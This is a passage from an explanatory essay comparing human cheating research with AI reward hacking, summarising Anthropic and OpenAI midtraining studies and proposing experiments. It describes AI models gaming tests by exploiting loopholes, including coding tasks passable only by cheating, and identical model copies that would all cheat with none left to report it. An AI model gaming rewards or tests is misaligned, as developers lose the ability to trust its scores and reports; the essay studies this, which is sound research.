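The advice examples looked least like the tests but worked with only 3 million tokens (word fragments). The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Models trained on dilemmas similar to the tests did worse on a broader assessment than the model trained to give advice. So good behaviour in one kind of test may predict little about behaviour in others, as with Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, but training on reasons seems to generalise more widely than training on actions.

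OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on 230,000 about AIs that chose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reinforcement learning in reasoning and coding. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents.

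The two results may be compatible. Anthropic followed its documents with fine-tuning and rewards for harmless behaviour, and found that the benefits lasted. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so nothing later in training supported the character that the documents described. Lindsey also cautions that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit tasks that reward exploits. A good character at the start is therefore weak protection if training keeps rewarding bad behaviour.

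### One network and many copies

Testing one model 1,000 times samples only one disposition, whereas a study of 1,000 people samples 1,000. Suppose the cheating rate varies across training runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Testing one finished model 10,000 times would measure that model's rate to within about a point, but the result could still be 15 points or more from the average run. Averaging the rates from nine training runs would reduce the standard error from 15 points to about 5. A small experiment on models may therefore collect thousands of answers and still sample fewer dispositions than Welsh and colleagues' puzzle study.

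This difference also affects the consequences. If 15% of people would cheat in some job, a company with 1,000 employees in that job should expect about 150 cheaters, and rarely fewer than 120 or more than 180. If 15% of training runs produced a model that always cheated in that job, a company using 1,000 copies of one model would find that either none or all 1,000 cheated. The average is the same, but if the copies cheated, there would be no honest ones among them to report it.

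Using copies of a model also removes an explanation that complicates human research, namely that dishonest people can seek out loosely supervised jobs. Models usually take the tasks they receive. But developers choose which models to keep. If they keep the ones with the best scores, and some of those scores come from undetected exploits, models will become more prone to exploits from one generation to the next, even if training never makes any single model more so.

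### Borrowing designs from psychology

The analogy is most useful for suggesting experiments. Researchers could train one set of models on early tasks with small loopholes, and another on the same tasks with the loopholes closed and the rewards matched. All the models would then face the same serious exploit. Closing the loopholes corresponds to having a computer score the early puzzles. A third set could skip the middle-sized loopholes, which would test the threshold model.

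Effron and colleagues' method would also work. Researchers could tell copies of one model that they had different numbers of tasks left and keep everything else the same. If the copies cheated more on what they believed was the last task, the cause would be that belief, not what training had rewarded.

Developers cannot use human cheating rates to estimate how likely small exploits are to lead a model to deliberate gaming. Each rate depends on the study's participants, task and payments. A model may make millions of rewarded attempts, and its developer chooses how much each attempt changes it. To estimate the probability for models, researchers would have to train many of them under realistic conditions and count how many progress to deliberate gaming.
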